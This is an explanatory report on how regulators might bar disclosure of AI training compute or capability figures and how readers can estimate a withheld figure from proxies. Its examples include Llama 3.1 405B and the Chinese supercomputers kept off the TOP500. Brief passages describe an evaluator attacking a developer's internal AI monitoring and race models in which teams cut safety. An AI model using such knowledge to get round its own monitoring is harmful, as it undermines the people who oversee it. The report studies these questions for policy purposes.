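# Substitute figures when regulators restrict disclosures about AI compute and capability

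## Why a regulator might bar an AI figure, and what counts as a substitute

AI companies describe their models partly with numbers, such as the amount of computation used in training, the size of the model, and its scores on standard tests. Governments use some of these numbers to decide which models to regulate. A regulator could also forbid a company to publish one of them, for instance because rivals or criminals might use it. The company could then publish a different number from which readers could learn much the same thing. Tobacco companies and oil producers have faced restrictions on particular figures for decades, but such restrictions are still mostly hypothetical for AI.

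Suppose a rule forbids a developer to publish its new model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The developer complies, but its release notes name the type of chip it used and give the chip-hours, which are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. A reader who knows the chip's maximum speed and can guess what share of that speed the training run achieved can multiply the three numbers to get a figure close to the forbidden one.

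A barred figure is a specific number that a rule forbids a firm to publish, in this case training compute. A proxy figure is another number, here chip-hours, from which a reader can work out all or part of the same information. The recovery error is the factor by which the reader's result differs from the true value. If training the model took 1e26 operations (10 to the power of 26) and the reader arrives at 1.5e26, the recovery error is a factor of 1.5.

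Substitution means publishing a proxy figure because a rule bars publishing the figure itself. If a developer published chip-hours for three models before any rule existed, and does so again for a fourth after the rule takes effect, the chip-hours are a proxy but not a substitute. A regulator who reads only the fourth model's release notes can't tell whether the developer is substituting.

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on decimal numbers. There is also no agreed standard for which operations to include, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns from a large and general body of data. The EU AI Act uses a cumulative count, which adds fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.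 One model can therefore have two accurate values. If a ban covered only the pre-training count, a developer could still publish the cumulative one. The article reports that the later stages take far less computation than pre-training, and where that is the case, the cumulative count would be a very close proxy for the banned figure.

A capability figure is a number meant to measure what a model can do, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard test) or an index built from many benchmarks. Compute and capability can each serve as a rough proxy for the other. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on AI regulation, defends compute as the best initial filter for risky models because it correlates with capability, but concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for risk. The law-journal article explains some of the mismatch between compute and capability. More compute lowers a model's prediction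 error quite smoothly, but ability at real tasks improves in less predictable steps, and better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. A compute figure should therefore be a better guide to capability when comparing models from the same year.

### Three kinds of restriction

A total ban forbids a firm to disclose the figure anywhere. The China Securities Regulatory Commission has a rule of this kind, though it was not written for AI. Its *上市公司信息披露暂缓与豁免管理规定*, which governs when listed companies may delay or omit disclosures, forbids them to leak state secrets through filings, answers to investors, press releases, interviews or any other channel. The same article forbids companies to promote their business by invoking secrecy. The commission included this ban because a few companies had advertised themselves that way and created a risk of leaks,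 according to its explanatory note, *《上市公司信息披露暂缓与豁免管理规定》立法说明*. Investors can learn something from the fact that a number is secret, even when the company discloses no numbers.

A channel ban forbids the figure in one place, such as official filings, but not in others. A developer under such a ban may not need a proxy, since it can publish the figure in a blog post instead.

A conditional permission lets a firm publish the figure if the firm meets certain terms. The firm may have to use a fixed definition, hold proof of the claim, or print a standard figure beside its own. For training compute, the regulator might require every published total to follow the EU's counting method. The firm would then be tempted to publish a related number under a name that the definition does not cover.

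### The readers a regulator might have in mind

The reason AI researchers discuss most for barring a figure is that publishing it could lead rivals to speed up. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should reveal more about the models they use internally. But it concedes that if a developer published the share of its compute spent on running internal models, not training them, a large increase could push competitors to accelerate their own automated research. The paper gives no example of this happening. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) says that sharing capability test results before a release could alert competitors, who might then rush their own products, and that a developer that learned it was behind might give up safety work to catch up.

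*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this worry, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can make up ground by choosing a lower *s*. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting safety. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

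The authors solve for the equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its safety level, under three states of knowledge. If no team knows any capability, its own included, every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*). If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weak take risks and the strong take fewer. If everyone knows everything, the leader looks at its lead Δ over the runner-up and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, which makes a close race the dangerous one. (In each case *s* stops at 1.) For two teams the formulas give these chances of disaster:

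| What the teams know | μ = 2, full enmity (*e* = 1) | μ = 1, half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information raises the danger, and in their model the safest state is one where no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. A ban on publishing cannot produce that state. A developer still knows its own test results, so a ban can at most turn public knowledge into private knowledge. In the model, that change lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 33% under full enmity, but raises it from 42% to 56% when enmity is halved and skill matters less, a reversal that Armstrong and colleagues note themselves. They also thought, in 2013, that real teams were close to ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.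 That is harder to believe of companies that test their models all the time.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager challenge a different assumption, that the most capable team is certain to win. Their model, which they summarize on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a measure of how decisive capability is. When luck matters a lot in the model, the race is safe whatever the teams know. As capability becomes more decisive, private knowledge is at first the most dangerous state, and public knowledge becomes more dangerous only in highly decisive races. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly summarizes this line of work as finding that publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners on safety almost guarantees a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading laboratories publish capability results and still invest in safety. This is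 weak support, because nobody can observe what those laboratories would have invested under secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying on any one model.

All of this theory treats a rival's capability as either known or unknown. A developer who can estimate a rival's capability from proxy figures to within a factor of two falls between these cases. Armstrong and colleagues mention fuzzy information as a possible refinement but don't develop it, so the theory doesn't show how exact a proxy must be before it defeats the purpose of a bar.

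Rivals might also use each other's figures to coordinate on holding back. Competition authorities have seen this in other industries, where sellers can signal to each other through public announcements, but extending it to compute is an inference. In AI, some people want the developers to coordinate. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the heads of the largest AI laboratories said in September 2026 that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A company that slows only if the others do has to see what they are doing, and a bar on compute figures would remove one way of doing so.

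Investors and customers need protection from figures that look comparable but aren't. If one developer reports only its final pre-training run and another adds fine-tuning and synthetic data, the second appears to have built the bigger model. This reason for barring a figure rests on the loose definition of training compute, not on any recorded case of harm to AI investors. It supports allowing disclosure under conditions much more than it supports banning it.

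The remaining readers are people who may misuse the information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) covers information sharing between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. One risk it lists is that an estimate of how useful a model would be for a specific misuse could reach a malicious actor and give him a motive to steal the model. Charnock and colleagues raise a related concern that details of how a company monitors its models could expose weak points in its safeguards.

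These readers differ in how good a proxy they need. A rival can use a number that is off by a factor of two to tell whether a competitor has begun a training run ten times larger than its last. A thief needs to know only which model is the most dangerous. For a customer choosing between two similar models, an error of a factor of 1.5 can reverse the ranking, so a loose proxy may do more harm than no number. A bar aimed at rivals or thieves must therefore cover even poor proxies, while a rule for customers works mainly by defining what the number means.

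### The case for openness

These numbers are useful to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues argue that benchmark results for internal models would let third parties notice jumps in capability in risky areas, and that people could later check a company's conduct against its published claims. Their best examples, though, involve outsiders with access to a company's systems. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found others after Anthropic and OpenAI let them examine safeguards that were not public. A bar on publication would still allow such arrangements. Charnock and colleagues also admit that outsiders struggle to verify a company's report without access to its systems, which makes a published number less valuable on its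 own.

So the argument for publication has to rest on people no company would invite in to see the figures, such as independent researchers, journalists and voters. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race is likely to promote secrecy and so make robust public debate about the risks harder. A legal bar would add to that secrecy. It could also affect safety research. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* argues that institutes which exchange even unfinished results can avoid duplicating each other's work, at some risk of leaking research that advances capabilities.

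Rosenbacke and colleagues want public accountability without capability figures. They ask laboratories to name the person who can stop a training run or a release, to state whether anyone has ever tested that power, and to publish two "clocks", the time it takes to build a system and the time it takes to check it. Laboratories could still publish most of this if a regulator barred compute figures. The building time might be an exception, because a reader who also knew the size of the data centre could infer something about the scale of the training.

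Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise in which the public gets a high-level summary and regulators or trusted outsiders get the detail. For compute they suggest normalised figures, and they point out that Anthropic already tracks a measure called "raw compute scaleup". But anyone who knows the earlier model's compute can multiply it by such a ratio to get the new model's. A regulator who barred the absolute number but allowed the ratio would therefore be explicitly permitting a substitute.

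### What present AI laws require, protect or forbid

The main American and European laws on advanced AI promote disclosure. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) and send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, and its quarterly summaries are confidential. The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act asks for reports on each model, including how the developer uses it. These regimes use compute mainly as a threshold. SB 53 sets its threshold at 1e26 FLOP, and the EU Act sets a total above which further duties apply.

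Confidentiality in these laws protects what a company tells the regulator but does not stop the company from publishing the same information. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish their confidential quarterly reports with the sensitive parts blacked out. A developer that withholds its training compute under such a regime does so by choice, so a proxy figure it publishes in the meantime does not count as a substitute.

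The most recent candidate for a restriction comes from China, where two ministries proposed on October 16, 2026 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture design, if the model meets any of three criteria: 1e26 FLOP of compute, 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), or a place in the global top ten on public evaluations. Based on ChinaTalk's reading of outside estimates, no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by October 20, and the largest had used about 2e25 FLOP.

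These controls cover transfers of technology. An interim duty to register exports has applied since the day of the announcement, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, lists four triggers: selling the technology abroad, licensing it abroad, passing control of it to a foreign owner, and any other case the commerce ministry specifies. Publishing a FLOP total is not on the list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* reported that the draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), dated November 20, describes both the list of technologies and the range of activities that need registration as unsettled, so the details may still change.

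The draft might still change what Chinese developers publish. A company that publishes a compute total above 1e26 FLOP, or a score that puts it in the top ten, supplies evidence that it needs a licence. This gives companies a reason to publish less, even though no rule forbids publishing these figures.

China's secrecy law could also prevent disclosure of an AI figure. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter of national security and interests that the authorities designate by legal procedure and that only a limited group may know for a set time. If the authorities designated a listed developer's compute total a state secret, the securities rule on state secrets would bar its disclosure through any channel. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether this has ever happened. A comprehensive AI law might one day settle the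 matter, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that no official draft exists.

None of these Chinese measures, as the lawyers and reporters describe them, contains a general ban on publishing AI compute or capability figures. Neither do the disclosure laws of California, New York and the EU, as Charnock and colleagues and the law-journal article describe them. Whether other jurisdictions have such a ban is an open question. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News. The request limited who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from publishing figures about them.

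## Working out a withheld compute figure from other numbers

Outside researchers already estimate training compute for models whose developers don't publish it. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, describes two methods. One multiplies the size of the model by the amount of text it learned from, and the other multiplies the time the chips ran by the speed they reached. The accuracy of either estimate depends on which inputs the reader has to guess.

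### Parameters and tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes during training, the usual estimate of its training compute *C* is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic for one parameter and one token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Training then works backwards through the calculation to find how the parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the estimate this way. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who summarize both methods on the Alignment Forum, write the 6 as 2 × 3.

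The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the same passage. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* omits this computation because it is small when the model is wide (it represents each token as a long list of numbers) and the passages are short. For Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, the omission lowers the estimate by about 4% at 8,192 tokens, the passage length used for most of the training. NVIDIA, which made the chips, uses a fuller count that is about 9% above the formula's estimate. The estimate can be much further off for small models. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) notes that attention can take more compute than all the parameters when the model is small enough.

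A reader can make a much larger mistake by using the wrong *N*. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, to process each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that estimates compute for a range of open models, therefore uses the active count for such models. If a developer announces a model with one trillion parameters but does not mention that only 50 billion are active, a reader who puts one trillion into the formula gets an answer 20 times too high.

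*D* is easy to misinterpret in a similar way. It counts every token the model processes, so a text processed three times counts three times. *D* can therefore differ from the size of the dataset, and Meta says it repeated some of its best sources.

### Chips and hours

The hardware calculation needs no knowledge of the model:

*C* ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's current guide, calculates compute for a model called ImageGPT, for which the developer gave only one figure, about 2,500 chip-days on V100 chips. The V100's peak speed is 125 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch AI multiplied 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, 125 trillion and 0.3 to get 8.1e21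 FLOP. It also had to assume the number format, because the developer hadn't specified it.

Utilisation is usually the input that outsiders have to guess. Sevilla and colleagues recommend 30% for large language models and 40% for other models. Epoch AI now gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large training runs, and looks at similar models from the same period when a developer has not reported utilisation. *How Green Can AI Be?* (2024), a study of AI's environmental impact, estimated chip-hours from compute for 93 models, assuming utilisation of about 27%. A reader who knows the exact chip-hours could therefore choose any utilisation from 27% to 50%, and the highest compute estimate would be nearly twice the lowest.

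The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, describes an even simpler version that multiplies chip-days by peak speed and ignores utilisation. The forum suggests it for initial assessments. The result is an upper limit, since no chip runs faster than its peak speed.

A reader without chip-hours may be able to get them from other numbers:

- Energy: divide the electricity used by the power each chip draws. The data centre also spends electricity on cooling and other equipment, so the reader has to subtract a share for those.
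- Emissions: divide the tonnes of carbon dioxide by the emissions per unit of electricity, which vary between grids, and then continue as for energy.
- Cost: divide the bill by the price of a chip-hour. At $2 an hour, $60 million buys 30 million chip-hours, and at $4 it buys 15 million.

Cost is the weakest of these, since a bill may also include staff, failed experiments or data. In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), since replaced by its newer work, Epoch AI warned that true costs could be several times higher or lower than its estimates. Epoch AI was estimating cost from compute, but estimating compute from cost involves the same uncertainty about prices.

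### Llama 3.1 405B with its total hidden

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of both calculations because Meta published the inputs and the answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and a total of 3.8e25 FLOP. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a web copy of Meta's model card (a fact sheet for users), gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 teraFLOP per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format in which Meta reports its utilisation.

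If Meta had left out the total, a reader could still multiply 6 by 405 billion by 15.6 trillion and get 3.79e25. That matches the published figure to the two digits Meta gives, perhaps because Meta used the same formula. So a reader could recover the figure Meta would have published, but the match is weaker evidence of how many operations the chips performed.

The hardware calculation gives 1.1e26 FLOP for 30.84 million hours at peak speed. At 30% utilisation the estimate is 3.3e25, and at 45% it is 4.9e25. Both are within a factor of 1.3 of the true figure. The peak-speed estimate is nearly three times too high and would put the model above the 1e26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53, although the true figure is well below it.

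Meta's own utilisation figures, 38% to 43%, give 4.2e25 to 4.7e25, which is also too high. Getting exactly 3.8e25 requires a utilisation of 35%. The estimates are too high partly because the chips were not always training. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, with 466 interruptions in one 54-day period. If a tenth of the time was lost, the effective utilisation was 34% to 39%. The model card's hours may also include training after the main run.

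The recovery error grows as the reader loses inputs:

| What the reader knows | What the reader has to guess | Estimate in FLOP | Largest recovery error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | Nothing | 3.8e25 | 1.0 |
| Chip-hours, chip type, number format | Utilisation (30–45%) | 3.3e25 to 4.9e25 | 1.3 |
| Number of chips, chip type, number format | Utilisation, and length of run (60–120 days) | 2.5e25 to 7.6e25 | 2.0 |
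| Chip-hours, chip type | Utilisation, and number format (16-bit or 8-bit) | 3.3e25 to 9.9e25 | 2.6 |
| Emissions, chip type, number format | Utilisation, and grid emissions (0.2–0.6 kg per kWh) | 2.3e25 to 1.0e26 | 2.7 |
| Parameters | Tokens (1.8–36 trillion) | 4.4e24 to 8.7e25 | 8.7 |
| Tokens | Parameters (8–405 billion) | 7.5e23 to 3.8e25 | 51 |

The guesses for run length and grid emissions are illustrative, and a well-informed reader could narrow them. The token range runs from Llama 2, which Meta trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, to the Qwen3 models in *UberWeb*, trained on 36 trillion. The parameter range covers Meta's Llama 3.1 family, since Meta trained its smallest model on about as many tokens as its largest.

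Withholding the parameter count or the token count makes compute harder to estimate than withholding any hardware figure, unless the reader can guess how the developer chose the model's size. Meta ran small experiments to find the most efficient split of its compute between parameters and tokens. For a total of 3.8e25 FLOP, the results pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. A reader who knew that ratio and the model's actual size of 405 billion parameters would estimate about 4.1e25 FLOP, which is off by only 7%. But Meta deliberately trained its smaller models for much longer than this ratio implies, so the same method gives an estimate about 45 times too low for the version with 8 billion parameters. Training compute for three models of that size in *UberWeb* ranges from 4.8e22 to 1.7e24 FLOP.

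Meta would also have found it hard to hide the chip-hours for its largest model. The model card gives a total of 39.3 million hours for the three models in the family, 7.0 million for the middle one and 1.46 million for the smallest. If Meta had left out the hours for the largest, a reader could have found them by subtracting the other two figures from the total. Statistical offices guard against this with complementary suppression, hiding other numbers in a table so that nobody can work out the withheld one.

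Even without the total, readers could have estimated the largest model's chip-hours from its emissions. The card lists 8,930 tonnes for the largest model and 2,040 for the middle one. Dividing the first figure by the second and multiplying by the middle model's 7.0 million hours gives 30.6 million, within 1% of the true number. The estimate is this close because Meta appears to have calculated emissions from chip-hours, at 700 watts per chip and about 0.41 kg per kWh, which makes the two proportional. If Meta had metered the electricity instead, emissions would track chip-hours less closely.

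The card's second emissions column, labelled "market-based", gives credit for purchases of clean electricity. It shows zero for all three models, so unlike the first column, it can't be used to estimate compute. Meta's documentation also does little to explain how the emissions were measured. In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, a question on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a reader points out that the paper Meta links to for its method seems to be about Google.

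Real readers also make mistakes that the table doesn't include. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 39.3 million chip-hours and 16.55 trillion tokens, but the hours are for the whole Llama 3.1 family and the token count is from Meta's projection. Notebookcheck also put the electricity at "over 11 GWh", although 39.3 million hours at 700 watts come to about 27.5 GWh. Anyone who worked back from 11 GWh would get about half of the largest model's true hours. The right numbers were all public when these mistakes were made, and a reader with only one or two proxies would have fewer ways to catch them.

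*How Green Can AI Be?* found similar problems when it calculated chip-hours in two ways from Epoch AI's database. For some fine-tuned models, one method gave the hours for training the original model and the other gave only the hours for fine-tuning. Other entries used the wrong speed for the chip. Readers who have both sets of inputs can spot such errors, so each proxy is more useful when a developer publishes others with it.

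### What the calculations miss

Training compute was easy to estimate for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta chose a design that runs all the parameters on every token and avoided more complex reinforcement learning after the main training run. More recent models often don't fit the estimation formulas as well.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The number of pre-training tokens doesn't include these answers. Writing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, since the model only makes predictions, and learning from it takes about six more. If a developer samples many answers but trains on only a few, writing the answers may take most of the compute.

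A 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives newsletter estimates how much compute reinforcement learning adds to pre-training. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it added about a fifth, so an estimate based only on pre-training would be too low by a factor of 1.2. For OpenAI's o1, Epoch AI's best guess was under a tenth. But the article reported that compute for reinforcement learning was growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four to five times a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of the total. If the two stages used equal compute, an estimate from pre-training tokens would be too low by a factor of two. An estimate from chip-hours can cover both stages, but utilisation is harder to guess because chips tend to be less busy when a model is writing text than when it is learning.

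Synthetic data, which is text that other models write for the new model to learn from, takes compute that may not appear in the new model's own figures. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget, according to Epoch AI, which considers this a relatively extreme case. The EU's count includes this compute. President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, left it out, as do Epoch AI's own estimates. The error in working out a withheld figure for phi-4 would depend on whether the regulator had barred disclosure of the total with synthetic data or the total without it.

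Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, can make this difference very large. DistilBERT needed only 3% of the compute used to train BERT, the model it copied. Including BERT's training would make the total more than 30 times higher. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, make the same criticism of the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, which did not include training R1, the model V3 learned from. A reader who converted the $6 million into chip-hours might get a reasonable figure for V3's own training run, but one far too low for all the compute used to develop it.

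Discarded runs raise the same problem. Developers try out versions they never release, and the compute used for them can't be worked out from the released model's parameters and tokens. A company's chip-hours may or may not include that compute.

The number format used in training matters only when estimating compute from hardware. An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP per second in FP8, an 8-bit format, which is twice its peak in BF16, a 16-bit format. A reader who assumes the wrong one will be off by about a factor of two, and some training runs mix formats. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting each operation equally in any format, so the format doesn't affect an estimate based on parameters times tokens.

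Developers may also use recomputation, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward calculation would raise the operations per parameter from six to eight, so the chip would do a third more work for the same model.

Casper and colleagues disagree with the Frontier Model Forum about which of these things belong in the total:

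| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Leave out | Include |
| Discarded versions | Leave out | Include |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave out unless the developer trains the models jointly | Include, unless it was already free and open |
| Work done only to reduce risks to society | No special rule | Leave out |
| Rounding and simplification | Allow, if the total changes by less than 5% | Allow reasonable estimates |

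The forum argues that operations should count only if they add to the final model's capability. Casper and colleagues reply that such narrow rules let developers move work into the exempt categories and report a low total. They also want developers to submit an itemized account that auditors can check. Both sides are discussing thresholds, not disclosure bans, but the counting rule also affects how well outsiders can estimate a withheld figure. Under the forum's rules, a reader who knows the parameters and tokens of a model like Llama 3.1 405B can estimate the total about as accurately as the developer is required to count it. A total counted the way Casper and colleagues propose would be much harder to estimate, because outsiders know so little about discarded work.

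### The Chinese supercomputers that left the TOP500

Some supercomputer operators have withheld the main figure for their machines, and outsiders have tried to work it out. The TOP500 ranks the world's most powerful supercomputers every June and November. To enter, an operator runs the Linpack benchmark, which solves a large set of equations, and submits the measured speed.

China stopped submitting its fastest machines to the list of the world's fastest supercomputers around 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Two of them, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, still appeared in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award. *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022) credits The Next Platform, an American technology publication, with first reporting that China was running two such machines. *Why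 Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, an analysis from the time, pointed to results from a quantum simulation on the new Sunway machine as a clue to its design and enormous scale.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe that simulation in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*. They used the machine to imitate a quantum computer and reached 1.2 exaFLOP (1.2 billion billion operations) per second in single precision, which uses 32-bit numbers. A computer can't run faster than its peak, so the peak was at least 1.2 exaFLOP per second. Readers can also calculate the peak from the paper's hardware figures. Each processor has six groups of cores, and a pair of groups can reach 4.7 teraFLOP per second. Three pairs make 14.1 teraFLOP per second per processor, and 107,520 processors make 1.52 exaFLOP per second. A table near the end of the paper gives the peak directly, as 1.5 exaFLOP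 per second.

The number of cores was a much worse guide. The paper gives 41,932,800 cores for the new machine. The machine's predecessor, Sunway TaihuLight, had 10,649,600 cores and a peak of 0.125 exaFLOP per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. A reader who assumed equally fast cores would have estimated a peak of 0.49 exaFLOP per second for the new machine, about a third of the peak in the paper, because the new cores were roughly three times faster.

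None of this gives the Linpack speed, which the TOP500 would have published. Linpack uses double-precision (64-bit) numbers, which a chip may process more slowly. Data Center Dynamics reports outside estimates of about 1.3 exaFLOP per second for OceanLight's peak speed and 1.05 for its sustained speed. For Tianhe-3, the estimates are 1.7 and 1.3. These are plausible, since TaihuLight reached 74% of its peak on Linpack and China's newer LineShine reached about 80%. If OceanLight's peak was between 1.3 and 1.5 exaFLOP per second, similar percentages would give it a Linpack speed between 0.96 and 1.2.

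That range is narrow, but it includes 1.0, the speed at which a machine counts as exascale. A government can use the estimate to judge roughly how much computing power China has, but not to determine whether China reached exascale before the United States. *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* reports 1.3 as OceanLight's peak and places it above Frontier, the American machine then at the top of the TOP500. That list ranks machines by measured speed, so an estimated peak doesn't settle which of the two would rank higher.

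In the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*, Jack Dongarra, who introduced the Linpack benchmark and co-founded the TOP500, said that nobody had sent him benchmark runs for the two machines and that their performance "remains a mystery". He later said the research papers had given experts a general idea of what the machines could do. The statements can both be true because the papers contained good proxies for peak performance but not the benchmark result.

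It isn't clear who decided to withhold the results. According to Tom's Hardware, Dongarra has said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit, and that the aim was to avoid American attention. This suggests that someone above the researchers made the decision, but the account is secondhand and names no one. The South China Morning Post says the Ministry of Science and Technology supervises supercomputing, but that doesn't show that the ministry gave the order. There is better evidence for the motive. The withdrawal followed American trade restrictions on the Sunway centre in Wuxi and on Sugon, another Chinese supercomputer maker, and in 2022 the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* linked the reluctance to share data to fear of sanctions.

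If the researchers were under such an order, they were barred from disclosing the Linpack result, at least in the TOP500. It is harder to say whether they published the figures in the papers as a substitute. Liu and colleagues had their own reasons to report the machine's scale and speed, because these were the achievement they wanted recognized. They might have published the same numbers even if the machine had been on the list. The case shows that scientific papers can reveal a withheld figure, but not that anyone published them to get around a ban.

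China's own list of its top 100 supercomputers for 2024 was no more open. It contained no exascale machine, and the 100 systems totaled 1.406 exaFLOP per second, about as much as outsiders attribute to OceanLight alone.

China returned to the TOP500 in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that debuted in first place. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports a measured speed of 2.198 exaFLOP per second and a peak of 2.736. Tom's Hardware suggests that China may have felt safe submitting it because its parts are all domestic and it reportedly had no public funding. Because LineShine's peak is public, it can also be used to test estimates based on core counts. Its 13.8 million cores would reach only 0.5 exaFLOP per second at the speed of OceanLight's cores, less than a fifth of the real peak.

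Fortune (2026) counted five publicly verified exascale computers worldwide: LineShine, three in the United States and one in Germany. The November list added no other large Chinese system (TOP500, 2026). OceanLight and Tianhe-3 still have no published Linpack results, so nobody outside China can tell how accurate the estimates of their performance were.

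## What AI developers publish while keeping training compute secret

Most leading AI developers keep their training compute secret, though no rule requires it. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, they do so to protect themselves from competitors. The figures they still publish are the closest evidence from AI, because they show which proxies exist and how accurate they are. They are much weaker evidence of whether developers under a ban would publish substitutes. A developer that chooses secrecy usually doesn't want readers to work out the number, while one under a ban might, for instance to impress investors. Developers under a ban could therefore publish more good proxies than secretive developers do now.

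Developers have recently become more secretive. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall occurred because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But developers that took part in both years also lost points: Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. They disclosed more about how their models performed on tests, though often not in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

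In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, disclosed its training compute (6.0e23 FLOP) and two proxies for it, electricity use (570,000 to 760,000 kWh) and carbon dioxide emissions (2 to 300 tonnes). In 2025 it disclosed none of the three. A company that wants to keep its compute secret has reason to withhold the proxies too, instead of publishing them as substitutes.

The 2024 figures also allow a small test of how well electricity use can stand in for compute. If AI21 used H100 chips drawing 700 watts each at 30% utilisation, its electricity use implies between 8.7e23 and 1.2e24 FLOP, or 1.4 to 1.9 times the published total. Subtracting power for cooling would bring the estimate closer to that total. The carbon figure would have been almost useless for this purpose, because its upper end is 150 times its lower end.

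### What company spending reveals

Anthropic has published a lot about what it pays for compute. It filed an S-1, the document required before a company sells shares to the American public, on October 26, 2026, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about the share offering. Securities law required Anthropic to describe its costs, so it did not volunteer the figures as a substitute for FLOP. They are probably more reliable than figures in a company blog post because, as Tech Trenches points out, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

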